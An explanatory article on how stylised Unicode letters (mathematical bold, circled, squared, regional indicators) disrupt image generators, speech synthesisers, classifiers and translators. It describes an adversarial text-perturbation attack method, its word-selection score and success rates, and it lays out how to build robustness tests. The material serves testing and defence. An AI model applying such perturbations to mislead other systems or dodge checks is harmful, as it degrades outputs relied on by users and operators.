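# How stylised letters in a prompt disrupt image generators and speech synthesisers

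## Stylised letters and how a model receives text

Stylised letters are Unicode characters that look like bold, circled, boxed or coloured versions of ordinary letters. Unicode is the standard that gives a number to each character in nearly all of the world's writing systems, and it contains several Latin alphabets besides the one on a keyboard. People use these extra alphabets in social media names and posts, where the text box usually has no button for bold or italics.

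People can usually still read a word in stylised letters, but software may not process it correctly. When one word of a prompt is stylised, an image generator (a system that draws a picture from a written description) may draw something else, and a speech synthesiser (a system that reads text aloud) may produce garbled audio. In *Style Attack Disguise*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute such failures to a difference between how people and models perceive text. Most of their experiments test text classifiers and translation systems, and there is little direct evidence on images and speech. However, developers have documented how image generators and speech synthesisers process text, so one can infer where a stylised word is likely to cause errors.

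### Code points and shapes

Every Unicode character has a code point, an identifying number written in base 16 after "U+". The small letter c is U+0063. The font determines the shape that appears on the screen, and the same code point can look quite different in different fonts, as the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2025), the standard for emoji, points out. When someone bolds a c in a word processor, it stays U+0063 and the program stores the bold formatting separately, so the formatting disappears if they paste the letter into a prompt box that accepts only plain text.

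A stylised letter behaves differently because its decoration is part of the character. The mathematical bold c is U+1D41C, and it keeps that code wherever someone pastes it. Unicode has mathematical letters like this because a bold H and a script H can stand for different things in a formula. Circled and squared letters serve as labels and signs. Regional indicators are 26 letter-like characters for making flags. Zhang and colleagues take their substitute letters from all of these families and from other stylistic fonts.

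Some letters in these families are also emoji. The Unicode Consortium counts the circled capital M as an emoji but not the circled small m, so a program that puts text into lower case can turn an emoji into an ordinary symbol. Among the squared letters with a filled background, A, B and O are also emoji for blood types and P is the emoji for parking, so a word in that style can appear in mixed colours.

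Stylised letters are visibly decorated, unlike homoglyphs, which are characters, often from another script, that look nearly the same as Latin letters. For example, few readers would notice that the а in "cаt" is the Cyrillic character U+0430. Stylised letters also differ from misspellings such as "kat", which change the spelling but use ordinary code points.

| Kind of text | "cat" | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
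|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | cat | U+0063, U+0061, U+0074 | 3 |
| Mathematical bold | 𝐜𝐚𝐭 | U+1D41C, U+1D41A, U+1D42D | 12 |
| Circled | ⓒⓐⓣ | U+24D2, U+24D0, U+24E3 | 9 |
| Squared | 🄲🄰🅃 | U+1F132, U+1F130, U+1F143 | 12 |
| Regional indicators | 🇨 🇦 🇹 | U+1F1E8, U+1F1E6, U+1F1F9 | 12 (without the spaces) |
| Homoglyph (Cyrillic а) | cаt | U+0063, U+0430, U+0074 | 4 |
| Misspelling | kat | U+006B, U+0061, U+0074 | 3 |

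### The pairing rule for flags

The table has spaces between the regional indicators so that they don't combine into flags. The Unicode Consortium defines two regional indicators in a row as an emoji flag sequence, and software that follows the standard displays the pair as a flag if the two letters spell a valid region code. Most of these codes belong to countries, such as CA for Canada, and some belong to territories. The Unicode Consortium also accepts UN for the United Nations and EU for the European Union.

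A program that scans an unseparated C-A-T from the left joins C and A into the Canadian flag and has T left over. A single regional indicator is not a valid flag, and the standard lets software show it as a specially styled capital letter. On many platforms, according to Zhang and colleagues, the letter is blue. Few people would read the resulting flag and T as "cat".

One separator is not enough to prevent this. If the writer puts a space only after the C, the remaining letters spell AT, the code for Austria, so both gaps need a space or an invisible character such as the zero-width space (U+200B). "Fish" becomes two flags, since FI is Finland and SH is Saint Helena. "Days" and "week", the words that Zhang and colleagues decorate in their introductory example, would not turn into flags if written in regional indicators, because DA, YS, WE and EK are not region codes.

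The display also depends on the device. Windows historically had no flag images in its emoji font and showed the two letters instead, according to UnicodeFYI's reference page *Regional Indicator*. An unseparated C-A-T could be readable on a Windows computer but turn into a flag on a phone, although both devices send the same code points to the model. For software that lacks a particular flag, the Unicode Consortium suggests showing either letters in dotted squares or a generic "missing flag" picture.

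### From three bytes to twelve tokens

Computers store code points as bytes, and UTF-8 is the usual way of doing so. It uses one byte for code points up to U+007F, which include the plain English letters, two bytes up to U+07FF, three up to U+FFFF and four above that. Plain "cat" takes three bytes: 63 61 74. In regional indicators it takes twelve:

- C: F0 9F 87 A8
- A: F0 9F 87 A6
- T: F0 9F 87 B9

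UTF-8 encodes the C, U+1F1E8, by writing the code point as 21 binary digits, splitting them into groups of three, six, six and six (000, 011111, 000111, 101000), and putting the marker 11110 before the first group and 10 before each of the others. All 26 regional indicators begin with F0 9F 87, so only the fourth byte distinguishes one letter from another. None of the twelve bytes occurs in plain "cat", so a model can connect the two spellings only if something in its training data links them. Two ordinary spaces as separators bring the total to 14 bytes, and two zero-width spaces bring it to 18.

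Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser usually cuts it into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, characters or bytes. Each token has an entry in the model's vocabulary. A common method, byte-level byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts with the 256 possible byte values. During training, it repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text and adds each joined piece to the vocabulary. "Cat" is common enough to be a single token in most English vocabularies. The twelve bytes of the regional-indicator spelling may match few of the joined pieces, and if they match none, the tokeniser produces twelve tokens.

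Twelve tokens is an upper limit, because each token covers at least one byte, and the actual number is often lower. Most emoji begin with the bytes F0 9F, so a vocabulary that covers emoji has probably joined those two into one token. It could even include the Canadian flag as a single token, in which case the model receives a flag and some fragments of a T. A tester has to run the system's tokeniser to find the actual number.

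Zhang and colleagues turn this fragmentation into a score. For a word w with m stylised versions, they average the number of tokens in each version, |T_j|, relative to the number in the plain word, |T_o|:

TIS(w) = (1/m) × Σ |T_j| / |T_o|

If plain "cat" is one token and every byte of the stylised versions becomes its own token, then "cat" takes 12 tokens in mathematical bold, 9 in circled letters and 12 in regional indicators, an average of 11.

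The score does not detect the loss of a whole word. WordPiece, the tokeniser of the language model DistilBERT, builds words from a fixed list of pieces and replaces any word it cannot build with a single "unknown" token. The ratio is then 1, the same as for an undamaged word, although the token does not show which word it replaced. A tokeniser with a vocabulary of single characters may return three unknown tokens for a stylised "cat", which preserves the length of the word but not its letters.

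Zhang and colleagues argue that fragments interfere with a model more than a single unknown token does, but their results on sentiment classification are mixed. When every word was in stylised letters, DistilBERT changed its answer on 87.10% of the sentences in one dataset, compared with 76.61% for RoBERTa, a language model with a BPE tokeniser. On a second dataset the order reversed, with 67.75% for DistilBERT and 82.55% for RoBERTa. The two models differ in more than their tokenisers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fragmentation.

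Zhang and colleagues propose that, in large language models, regional indicators also call up associations with countries, which interfere with the meaning of the sentence. This hypothesis is plausible because online text contains far more flags than words spelled in regional indicators, but the researchers did not measure the effect inside a model.

### From prompt to picture

An image generator's text encoder converts the tokens into vectors, or lists of numbers, which the generator uses to guide the drawing. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhang and Tang, 2024), a survey with additions up to 2026, describes how developers moved from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to the language model T5 and then to models that process both text and images. A new encoder can bring a different tokeniser, so a result for one generator may not hold for the next.

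Qwen-Image, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is an example of the newest type. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the system first places the user's prompt in a template that begins with a fixed instruction to describe the colour, quantity, text, shape, size and texture of the objects, and the spatial relationships between them and the background. The tokeniser then splits the result into tokens. Qwen's language models use byte-level BPE, so a stylised word should reach the model as fragments rather than as an "unknown" token.

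The tokens go to the text encoder, Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters. Qwen-Image takes the output of the encoder's last layer, which contains one vector per token. In "draw me a cat", the first three words supply about three vectors, and a stylised "cat" could supply up to twelve. The Qwen team kept the encoder frozen, so training Qwen-Image did not change how it processes regional indicators. The image-drawing part could in principle learn to compensate, but only if stylised words occurred often enough in its training captions.

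The next component is the denoising network, which has about 20 billion parameters and turns random noise into a compressed image. Qwen-Image trains it with a method called flow matching. In Zhang and Tang's notation, training mixes noise x₀ with a real image x₁ in varying proportions,

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁,

and the network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the image. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and moves in the predicted direction in a series of steps. The text vectors take part in every step. A stylised word can therefore push the picture off course from the very beginning, even when the seed, the number that fixes the starting noise, stays the same.

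Finally, a decoder expands the compressed image into pixels. It receives no text, so it is an unlikely place for the fault to arise.

An image generator can produce the wrong picture even when the encoder understood the word. Zhang and Tang cite research in which generators failed to use information that their text vectors contained, and they recommend analysing the encoder, the generator and the connection between them separately. The Qwen team trained Qwen-Image heavily on drawing written text inside pictures, and the template mentions text explicitly, so the system might treat decorated letters as lettering to draw. That would be a different error from failing to recognise the word "cat".

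### From text to speech

Many speech synthesisers first clean up the text. This stage may write out numbers and abbreviations, and it often converts words into phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. "Cat", for example, has three. An acoustic model then converts the phonemes into a description of the sound, and a vocoder turns that description into a waveform.

Depending on its rules, the clean-up stage might convert stylised letters to plain ones, drop them, or replace them with the names of the symbols. The Unicode Consortium maintains short names for emoji partly for use in text-to-speech, so software that follows them could read an unseparated C-A-T as "flag: Canada" and then a letter. The speech would still be clear, because the acoustic model receives only phonemes it supports, but the words would be wrong.

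CosyVoice 2, also from Alibaba, has no phoneme stage (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It feeds raw text to a BPE tokeniser and learns pronunciation from context. This simplifies data preparation but removes one place where a system could catch unusual characters. An operator can still add a clean-up step before the tokeniser.

Du and colleagues give the tokeniser one special rule, which blocks any token that contains more than one Chinese character so that no single token stands for too long a stretch of sound. Stylised letters create the opposite problem, because one syllable can take up to twelve tokens, most of them bytes that correspond to no sound.

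The text tokens go to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that Du and colleagues trained to continue a sequence of text tokens with speech tokens. Each speech token represents 1/25 of a second. The model produces them one at a time, and each depends on the text and on the earlier speech tokens. An error in one word can therefore spread to its neighbours, as reported in the published demonstration with "cat". A second model, which again uses flow matching, converts the speech tokens into a Mel spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. This step also adds the speaker's voice. A vocoder then produces the waveform.

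CosyVoice 2 also has a streaming mode, in which it begins speaking before it has the whole text. It alternates between five text tokens and fifteen speech tokens, or 0.6 seconds of audio. If a sentence opens with "cat" in regional indicators and the tokeniser produces one token per byte, the model has only the C and one byte of the A when it must produce the first 0.6 seconds of speech. With plain text, it would have the whole word and several more. This follows from the design, and it suggests that testers should run the streaming and non-streaming modes separately.

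### What counts as the fault

A system has the fault if and only if readers still see the same word and the output changes in a way the author did not ask for.

Zhang and colleagues use a simpler criterion for their attacks on classifiers and translation systems. The altered text should look similar to the original, and the model's answer should differ. This works when the answer is a label such as "positive" or "negative", but not for an image generator, which can draw many different cats for the same prompt. A different cat is ordinary variation, but a flag in place of the cat is a fault if the reader saw the word "cat" in the prompt.

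That proviso excludes some cases that look like failures. If C-A-T appears on the author's screen as a Canadian flag and a T, a generator that draws something Canadian has responded reasonably to what the author saw. The same output is a fault if the author saw three readable letters. A test report should therefore record how the prompt looked on screen as well as its code points.

It can be harder to tell what the writer of a prompt intended. Someone who asks for a poster with the word 𝐂𝐀𝐓 on it may want the bold letters in the picture. A listener might accept some extra stress on a bold word, since people use bold type for emphasis and CosyVoice 2 has a tag for emphasising words. A test avoids most of this ambiguity if the prompt asks for an object, or for a sentence in a neutral voice, so that the styling has no obvious purpose.

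## The reported failures and the strength of the evidence

The direct evidence for this fault in image generators and speech synthesisers consists of two demonstrations in one figure. Zhang and colleagues present them at the end of *Style Attack Disguise*, after their experiments on text, as a sign that the problem may extend to other kinds of system.

### The two demonstrations

The image demonstration uses the prompt "Please draw me a cat". When the researchers put "cat" in stylised letters, Qwen-Image produced what the caption calls "flag-related content" instead of a cat. The speech demonstration uses the sentence "Once upon a time, there was a magical cat who could fly". When "cat" was stylised, CosyVoice produced badly distorted audio, which also affected the surrounding words and made the speech hard to understand.

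Zhang and colleagues do not name the flags or the substitute characters in the caption, and they print the stylised word as a small picture, so a reader cannot copy its code points. The flags suggest that the characters were regional indicators, which the researchers also used in their text experiments, along with mathematical letters and other fonts. They do not state whether anything separated the three letters. Without a separator, C and A form the Canadian flag on many screens, and a Canadian picture would be a reasonable response to what the prompt's author saw. A Canadian flag in the image would point to this pairing rule as the cause, while a mixture of flags would fit the looser association with countries that Zhang and colleagues propose for language models.

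Zhang and colleagues also do not give the seeds or the number of images and recordings they made, which a tester would want in order to repeat the demonstrations. They report no scores for the images or the audio, and no listening test for the audio.

They also name the synthesiser only as "CosyVoice", which is a family of models. Their paper dates from October 2025. The developers' release notes, *Fun CosyVoice3 0.5B 2512* (2025), list the CosyVoice 3 model as a December 2025 release, so the demonstration probably used CosyVoice 2 or the original version. The version matters for explaining the fault, because the previous section's account of tokens and streaming applies to CosyVoice 2.

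### What one failure can establish

If each demonstration is one failure in one trial, it gives very little information about how often the fault occurs. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower limit is the failure rate at which a result at least this bad would have a probability of only 2.5%, and in a single trial that probability equals the failure rate itself. The upper limit is 100% because a system that always fails would also have produced this result. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fault that occurs once in 40 runs to one that occurs every time.

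More trials narrow the interval quickly. If all n trials fail, the lower limit is the solution of pⁿ = 0.025:

p = 0.025^(1/n)

Five failures in five trials give a lower limit of 47.8% on the failure rate, ten in ten give 69.2%, and twenty in twenty give 83.2%. A tester could generate twenty images from the same prompt in an afternoon and learn far more about the failure rate than the published figure shows.

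Even the 2.5% figure holds only if the researchers chose the trial before they saw its result. People often choose illustrations because they are striking. If a system fails in 5% of runs and someone runs it 20 times, there is a 64% chance of at least one failure that they could publish. The interval also applies only to repeated runs of the same prompt on the same system, not to "dog", circled letters or another generator.

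The image demonstration is still good evidence that the fault can happen. A generator would rarely produce flags from a plain-text request for a cat, so the stylised letters are the likely cause. The speech demonstration is weaker evidence because speech synthesisers sometimes produce garbled audio from plain text too. A recording of the plain sentence made with the same seed would help to rule that out, and several pairs of recordings would be better.

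### The measured results on text

Zhang and colleagues collected much more data on text, using two versions of their method. The light version first restyles the word that a scoring formula ranks as most vulnerable, then restyles more words until the model's answer changes or the method has used 25 queries. The strong version restyles every word at once and uses one query.

For sentiment classifiers, the researchers report the attack success rate, the share of test inputs where the altered text changes the model's answer. They used the datasets SST5, which contains sentences from film reviews graded on a five-point scale, and Emotion, which contains short messages labelled by the feeling they express. For translation, they report the relative loss in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference.

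| System and task | Measure | Light: some words restyled | Strong: all words restyled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST5 | Attack success rate | 44.48% | 87.10% |
| RoBERTa, SST5 | Attack success rate | 42.13% | 76.61% |
| DistilBERT, Emotion | Attack success rate | 41.20% | 67.75% |
| RoBERTa, Emotion | Attack success rate | 57.95% | 82.55% |
| OPUS-MT, English to French | Loss in BLEU | 55% | 63% |
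| OPUS-MT, English to Chinese | Loss in BLEU | 63% | 77% |
| Google Translate, English to French | Loss in BLEU | 54% | 86% |
| Google Translate, English to Chinese | Loss in BLEU | 43% | 87% |
| Alibaba Translate, English to French | Loss in BLEU | 61% | 92% |
| Alibaba Translate, English to Chinese | Loss in BLEU | 53% | 96% |
| Baidu Translate, English to French | Loss in BLEU | 56% | 86% |
| Baidu Translate, English to Chinese | Loss in BLEU | 50% | 95% |
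| Three large language models, sentiment | Attack success rate | 88–99% | Lower than light |

These results show that stylised letters disrupt a wide range of text systems, including commercial ones. With every word restyled, the three commercial translation services lost a larger share of their BLEU score than OPUS-MT, a research model. However, BLEU does not separate wrong translations from missing ones. A service that copied the stylised words into its output unchanged would also lose most of its score, although a user would notice that error immediately.

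The classifier results are less remarkable because many other ways of altering text also fool these classifiers. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with nine others. On SST5 with DistilBERT, two of these did slightly better than the light version, with success rates of 45.16% and 46.11%, but they needed about 11 and 29 queries on average, while the light version needed about 4.

The success rates of the light and strong versions are also hard to reconcile with the description of the method. If the light version keeps failing on a sentence of fewer than 25 words, it should end up restyling every word. It should then succeed about as often as the strong version, but it succeeds much less often on the classifiers. The researchers may have limited the number of restyled words without saying so, or used different characters in the two versions.

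Zhang and colleagues report no test of whether people could read the altered text. They use a computed semantic similarity score, which is above 0.95 for the light version on the classifiers and about 0.80 for the strong one. If a language model computes this score, as is common, it may struggle with stylised letters just as the tested systems do. A sentence that people read easily could then score low, and a high score would not prove that people can read the text.

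#### Large language models

The three large language models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, used as sentiment classifiers through a prompt template. The light version succeeded on 88–99% of inputs with an average of 2.27 to 7.76 queries. Those rates are high partly because the method could try again after a failure. If every query had the same independent chance of success, averages of 2.27 and 7.76 queries would mean chances of about 44% and 13% per query. The real queries are not independent, since each one restyles more of the sentence, but the calculation shows how repeated attempts can turn a modest chance per query into a success rate above 90%.

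The strong version did worse than the light one on these models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a sentence entirely in stylised letters leads the model to detect the styling and recover the original text. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) offers some support from a related case, reporting that popular language models often recognise a homoglyph and restore the original character but fail on particular ones. Google's Gemini, for instance, did not recognise one lookalike of the digit 7 that people read easily. Recognition therefore seems to depend on the individual character as well as the amount of styling.

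The rate may also be lower because Zhang and colleagues counted only replies that strictly followed the instructions. If heavy styling made a model ignore the required format more often, the count would leave out some of the worst failures.

#### Why the rates do not apply to images or speech

The percentages in the table don't estimate how often one stylised word will spoil a picture or a recording. The light version makes up to 25 attempts to find words that change the answer, whereas people usually decorate a word in a prompt once, and for other reasons. The strong version restyles whole sentences rather than a single word.

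The outputs also differ. A classifier chooses from a short list of answers, so a small disturbance can change its answer for a sentence near the border between two of them. On SST5, a change from "positive" to "very positive" counts as a success. An image generator that receives a slightly disturbed description may still draw a good cat. But "cat" carries nearly all the content of the image prompt, so losing it could do more damage than losing one word from a film review. The true rate for images could therefore be lower or higher than the rates for text.

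The best argument for a connection is that Qwen-Image and CosyVoice 2 both contain models related to Qwen2.5-7B. If that model has difficulty with stylised letters, the related models may too. But the sentiment test measures the model's written answer, while Qwen-Image uses vectors from its encoder and the CosyVoice developers trained their model to produce a different output. The relationship makes the fault more plausible in both systems but doesn't establish a failure rate for either.

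### Screen readers

Stylised letters were already causing problems in speech software before these demonstrations. Screen readers convert on-screen text into speech or braille, mainly for blind people. The developers of NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, have documented the fault in the program's change notes.

NVDA's *Add Unicode Normalization to speech and braille*, from 2024, records that the program could not speak bold or italic Unicode letters by default, or show them in braille. The developers added an option to normalise text, which replaces variant characters with standard ones before the program speaks them. NV Access, which develops NVDA, announced the option with version 2024.3 and gave bold and italic characters on social media as an example of its use. Users had to switch it on, and for speech it covered only some kinds of reading. The developers later extended it to all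 speech, including single characters.

The option missed some styles because it relied on NFKC, a standard form of Unicode that converts many stylised letters to plain ones but leaves regional indicators and white letters in dark squares or circles unchanged. According to NVDA's *Normalize decorative Unicode letters not handled by NFKC*, the program either read out the full Unicode names of these characters or skipped them. When the names are read out, "cat" in regional indicators becomes 15 words, starting with "regional indicator symbol letter C". When the characters are skipped, the listener may not realise that a word is missing.

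In spring 2026 the developers added a table that converts each of these characters to its plain letter before NFKC runs. A copy of NVDA with this change reads them as ordinary letters if the user has switched normalisation on. Normalisation can also remove characters that a listener needs. Laasala (2026), in *Acute accent lost from speech output*, reported that it turned a standalone acute accent into a space, so the accent was not spoken.

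The NVDA notes are stronger evidence than the CosyVoice demonstration in that they identify the affected characters and NVDA's developers accepted the fault as real, but they do not give a failure rate. The two failures also differ, so a tester should look for both. NVDA passed the synthesiser the wrong words, or characters it could not speak, whereas CosyVoice produced distorted sound that spread to neighbouring words.

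### Replications and newer systems

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of either "cat" demonstration, on the original systems or on newer ones. In *Hijacking Text Heritage*, Dilworth (2026) discusses the work of Zhang and colleagues and predicts that stylised letters will confuse software that identifies authors by their writing style, though the altered passages would be very conspicuous. This prediction concerns text, not image generation or speech synthesis.

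The Qwen-Image demonstration used a model that its developers have since replaced. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with a newer text encoder, Qwen3-VL, and a separate language model that rewrites the user's prompt in more detail before the generator receives it. The rewriting model could fix the fault by turning a stylised "cat" into the plain word, or make it worse by expanding a misread word into a long description of a flag. The team trained it on prompts that they had simplified, made more colloquial or stripped of visual detail, but they do not list stylised letters among these changes.

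The evaluation of Qwen-Image-2.0 consists of a public ranking, in which users compare pictures without knowing which model made them, and selected examples alongside other systems, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. Many of these examples test whether a generator can draw written text correctly. A system can draw letters very well and still misread a stylised letter in its prompt, so the results do not show how any of these models would handle the stylised "cat".

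*CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is more directly relevant because its developers tried to improve the reading of unusual characters. They explain that hand-written clean-up rules struggle to cover all special symbols. They added training data that pairs raw text with a correct reading. A rule-based clean-up program produced some of this data, and a large language model produced some by either cleaning up raw text or converting ordinary transcripts back into raw text. They state that the new system handles "various special symbols" better, but give no figures and do not list the symbols. If the clean-up program or the language model dropped stylised letters while preparing the data, the synthesiser may have learned to drop them too.

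Other recent tests of speech synthesis focus on different problems. *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) examines numbers, dates, names and sentences that mix languages. It found that numbers and dates remain a substantial source of errors, so even common departures from plain words can cause difficulty. Some apparent errors, however, came from the speech recogniser that transcribed the audio.

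#### Related tests with unfamiliar characters

In the closest work on speech synthesis, *Pixel-TTS*, Arigala, Gangwar and colleagues (2026) built a synthesiser that receives each character as a 16-by-16-pixel image. Characters with similar shapes therefore produce similar vectors. They compared it with a conventional model that has a vocabulary of 75 characters and often treats any other character as padding. They report that the image-based model is better at handling homoglyphs and digits used in place of letters. This supports the idea that the code points cause the trouble when the shapes are familiar. However, the conventional model takes single characters as input and CosyVoice 2 takes BPE tokens, so the two may fail differently.

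Arigala and colleagues also tested both models on languages that neither had learned, which introduced unfamiliar characters such as accented letters. The table gives the share of these characters in each test set and the word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference text.

| Language | Unfamiliar characters | WER, conventional model | WER, picture-based model |
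|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.5% | 71.49% | 66.48% |
| French | 0.8% | 63.95% | 62.56% |
| Dutch | 0.07% | 47.14% | 44.30% |

The picture-based model did better in all three languages, but its advantage did not rise with the share of unfamiliar characters. It gained 2.8 percentage points in Dutch, which had almost no unfamiliar characters, and only 1.4 in French. Most of the errors probably come from using an English model to pronounce a foreign language, so the figures cannot show how much the unfamiliar characters worsened the results.

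*Pixel-KWS* (2026) isolates the effect of the characters better, although it tests a different task. A keyword spotter listens for a word that the user has typed. The experiment replaced letters in the typed word with homoglyphs, which look almost the same to a person, and left the audio unchanged, so any change in performance had to come from the text encoder. It measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where false alarms and missed words are equally common. For a model that reads characters by code point, this rate rose sharply, by about 31 percentage points on one test set and 25 on another. A similar design would work for a synthesiser, with only the code points of one word changed and the voice, seed and sentence kept fixed.

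## Choosing the test words, characters and controls

A test for this fault compares the output from a plain prompt with the output from the same prompt with one word, the target word, in stylised letters. To build the test set, the tester chooses prompts that the system handles well, picks a target word in each, picks the styles, checks that people can read the result, and adds control versions that rule out other explanations. It is best to write these choices down before running anything, because a tester who picks words after seeing which ones fail will overestimate how often the fault occurs.

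### Prompts that work in plain text

If a generator draws a cat only half the time when the prompt is plain, its failures on the stylised prompt are weak evidence that the styling caused them. The tester should therefore run each plain prompt with about 20 seeds and keep it only if nearly all the outputs are correct. If all 20 are correct, the estimated lower bound on the true success rate is 83.2%, by the same calculation as for 20 failures.

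Short descriptions of familiar objects are a good starting point because anyone can check whether the picture shows the object. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, tested Stable Diffusion, an older image generator, on prompts including existing image captions and simple prompts from ChatGPT, such as "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky". Before they altered any text, the pictures matched the simple prompts (average similarity score 27.61) more closely than the captions (24.99).

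The rest of the prompt should not give the target word away. A system could guess "cat" in "Draw me a cat chasing a mouse" without reading the word. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* replaced the 8 in a well-known puzzle about an 8-gallon jug with a character that people read as 6, and Gemini still solved the textbook version with 8 gallons. An image generator that contains a language model might fill in a familiar phrase in the same way, so a correct picture would not prove that it had read the stylised word.

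Earlier prompts can also reveal the word to the generator. The same researchers left Claude out of their main experiment because it required an account, and they thought saved prompts might influence later answers. If a generator works through a chat, the tester should open a new session for every version of a prompt.

### The published word score

Zhang and colleagues choose which words to restyle with a score that they can calculate without running the system under test. It combines AIS, the importance of a word to the sentence, with TIS, the ratio described earlier between a word's tokens after and before restyling:

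AIS(w) = ‖f(x) − f(x without w)‖

V(w) = 0.5 × AIS(w) + 0.5 × TIS(w)

Here x is the sentence and f(x) is the vector that a separate language model computes for it. AIS is the distance between the sentence's vectors with and without the word. AIS stands for "attention importance scoring", although the formula does not use attention weights. Zhang and colleagues restyle the word with the highest V first.

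The table applies the score to "Please draw me a cat". The AIS values are invented for illustration. The TIS values follow the earlier calculation for "cat", counting one token per plain word and one per byte of a restyled word. For "cat", V is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 11 = 5.90, and for "draw" it is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 14.67 = 7.48.

| Word | AIS (invented) | TIS (from the assumptions) | V | V after rescaling |
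|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please | 0.05 | 22.00 | 11.03 | 0.52 |
| draw | 0.30 | 14.67 | 7.48 | 0.48 |
| me | 0.05 | 7.33 | 3.69 | 0.12 |
| a | 0.02 | 3.67 | 1.84 | 0.00 |
| cat | 0.80 | 11.00 | 5.90 | 0.70 |

"Draw" ranks above "cat", and "Please" ranks above both, although the picture would probably look much the same without "Please". This happens because the two parts of the score have different scales. If the sentence vectors have a length of 1, as is common, AIS cannot exceed 2, so it can add at most 1 to V. Under the assumptions in the table, each extra letter adds 1.83 through TIS, so the score then ranks the words by length.

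Rescaling AIS and TIS to run from 0 to 1 within the sentence solves the problem here and puts "cat" first, as the last column shows. Zhang and colleagues may have done something similar without saying so. Their diagram of the method gives example scores of 0.05 for "a" and 0.47 for "How", but the printed formula cannot give a one-token word a score below 0.5.

The ranking also depends on the tokeniser. If every stylised word becomes a single "unknown" token, the order among words that were one token before styling depends only on AIS. Two systems could therefore receive different target words for the same prompt, which would make their failure rates hard to compare.

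### Choosing the word by its effect

Gao and colleagues use the image generator itself to measure how important each word in a prompt is. They delete each word in turn, generate a set of pictures from the shortened prompt, and calculate how much these pictures differ from those for the full prompt. The word whose deletion changes the pictures most counts as the most important.

This method takes much more computation than the score. "Please draw me a cat" has five words, so it needs pictures for six texts. Gao and colleagues typically use 15 pictures per text in their evaluation, which would make 90 pictures for this prompt. Their simple prompts averaged 10.41 words, and a search that introduced typing errors took 19.43 queries on average, each generating the pictures for one text. Ranking the words therefore took more than half of the queries.

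After choosing a word, Gao and colleagues try five altered versions of it and keep the most damaging one. This method suits finding weaknesses, but not estimating how often ordinary users will meet the fault. When the researchers instead made random changes to words they thought were important, Stable Diffusion still drew many of the pictures correctly. A reliability test should count such successes too, so the tester should choose the styling in advance.

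For short image prompts, choosing the noun that names the main object is usually enough. The word-deleted version, which the test needs anyway as a control, will confirm that the noun matters. Longer prompts may justify the full ranking by deletion.

Deletion is less useful for speech, because removing any word from the prompt also removes it from the recording. A tester can instead choose nouns that are easy to recognise by ear and have no sound-alikes, which rules out "flower" and "flour". The words should appear at the beginning, middle and end of sentences, since a synthesiser in streaming mode has less text available at the beginning.

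Testing ten words with 15 seeds each is also better than testing one word with 150 seeds. Running all 150 seeds on "cat" gives a precise failure rate for that word but doesn't measure how often "horse" fails.

### Choosing the characters

The test should include the styles that the system's users actually type. Mathematical bold, circled letters, squared letters and regional indicators cover the main families of stylised letters in the work of Zhang and colleagues. The tester should report results for each family separately, because an average could hide the fact that a system reads bold letters perfectly but always fails on regional indicators.

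Some alphabets are incomplete. Squared letters and regional indicators exist only as capitals, and the mathematical italic alphabet has a gap at the lowercase h because Unicode already had that letter as the symbol for Planck's constant, U+210E. A script that calculates each italic letter from its position in the alphabet will put an unassigned code point into "fish" or "horse". The tester should therefore save the code points of every prompt and check that the system's text box has not changed them.

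The share of characters that changed also belongs in the report. *Pixel-KWS* defined replacements for only some characters, using ten homoglyphs and eight digits that resemble letters. With every eligible character replaced, the homoglyphs changed 67% of all characters and the digits 42%. Comparing the two at that setting would make the digits look less harmful partly because they changed less of the text.

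The share of letters replaced can matter a great deal in speech. Arigala and colleagues replaced letters in whole sentences with homoglyphs. As they raised the probability of replacement from 10% to 100%, the word error rate rose from 26.67% to 119.55% for their conventional synthesiser and from 5.00% to 34.88% for their picture-based one. This suggests that results for words with one styled letter should be kept separate from those for fully styled words, though the figures do not predict the effect of a single stylised word. The fully styled word should come first, since people usually decorate whole words.

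### Checking that people can read the word

An unwanted output counts as a fault only if readers still see the same word, so the tester needs evidence from readers. The similarity score that Zhang and colleagues use can't replace this evidence, because it probably comes from a language model. *reWordBench* (2025), a test set for models that score chatbot answers, also uses a model to check some of its altered texts, and accepts those with a similarity to the original of at least 0.7. Using a model is more reasonable there, because those texts are produced by translation, speech recognition or deleting words, and consist mostly of ordinary letters.

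A model's success doesn't prove that people can read the text either. In the homoglyph experiments, chatbots correctly answered a familiar question in which nearly every character had changed, although the researchers considered it hard for people to read.

The number of changed letters is also a poor guide to legibility. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, showed online workers two altered versions of a word, without the original, and asked which was easier to read. They used the share of letters changed, and how far down a list of lookalikes each replacement came, to predict whether a version was legible. The predictions had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.665, slightly below the 0.677 from calling every word legible.

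Seth and colleagues also trained a model on pictures of the words, and it reached about 0.91. They used only characters up to U+2FFF, a range that includes circled letters but excludes squared letters, regional indicators and nearly all mathematical letters. They also drew all characters in one font. Their model could help screen circled words, but the other families need human readers.

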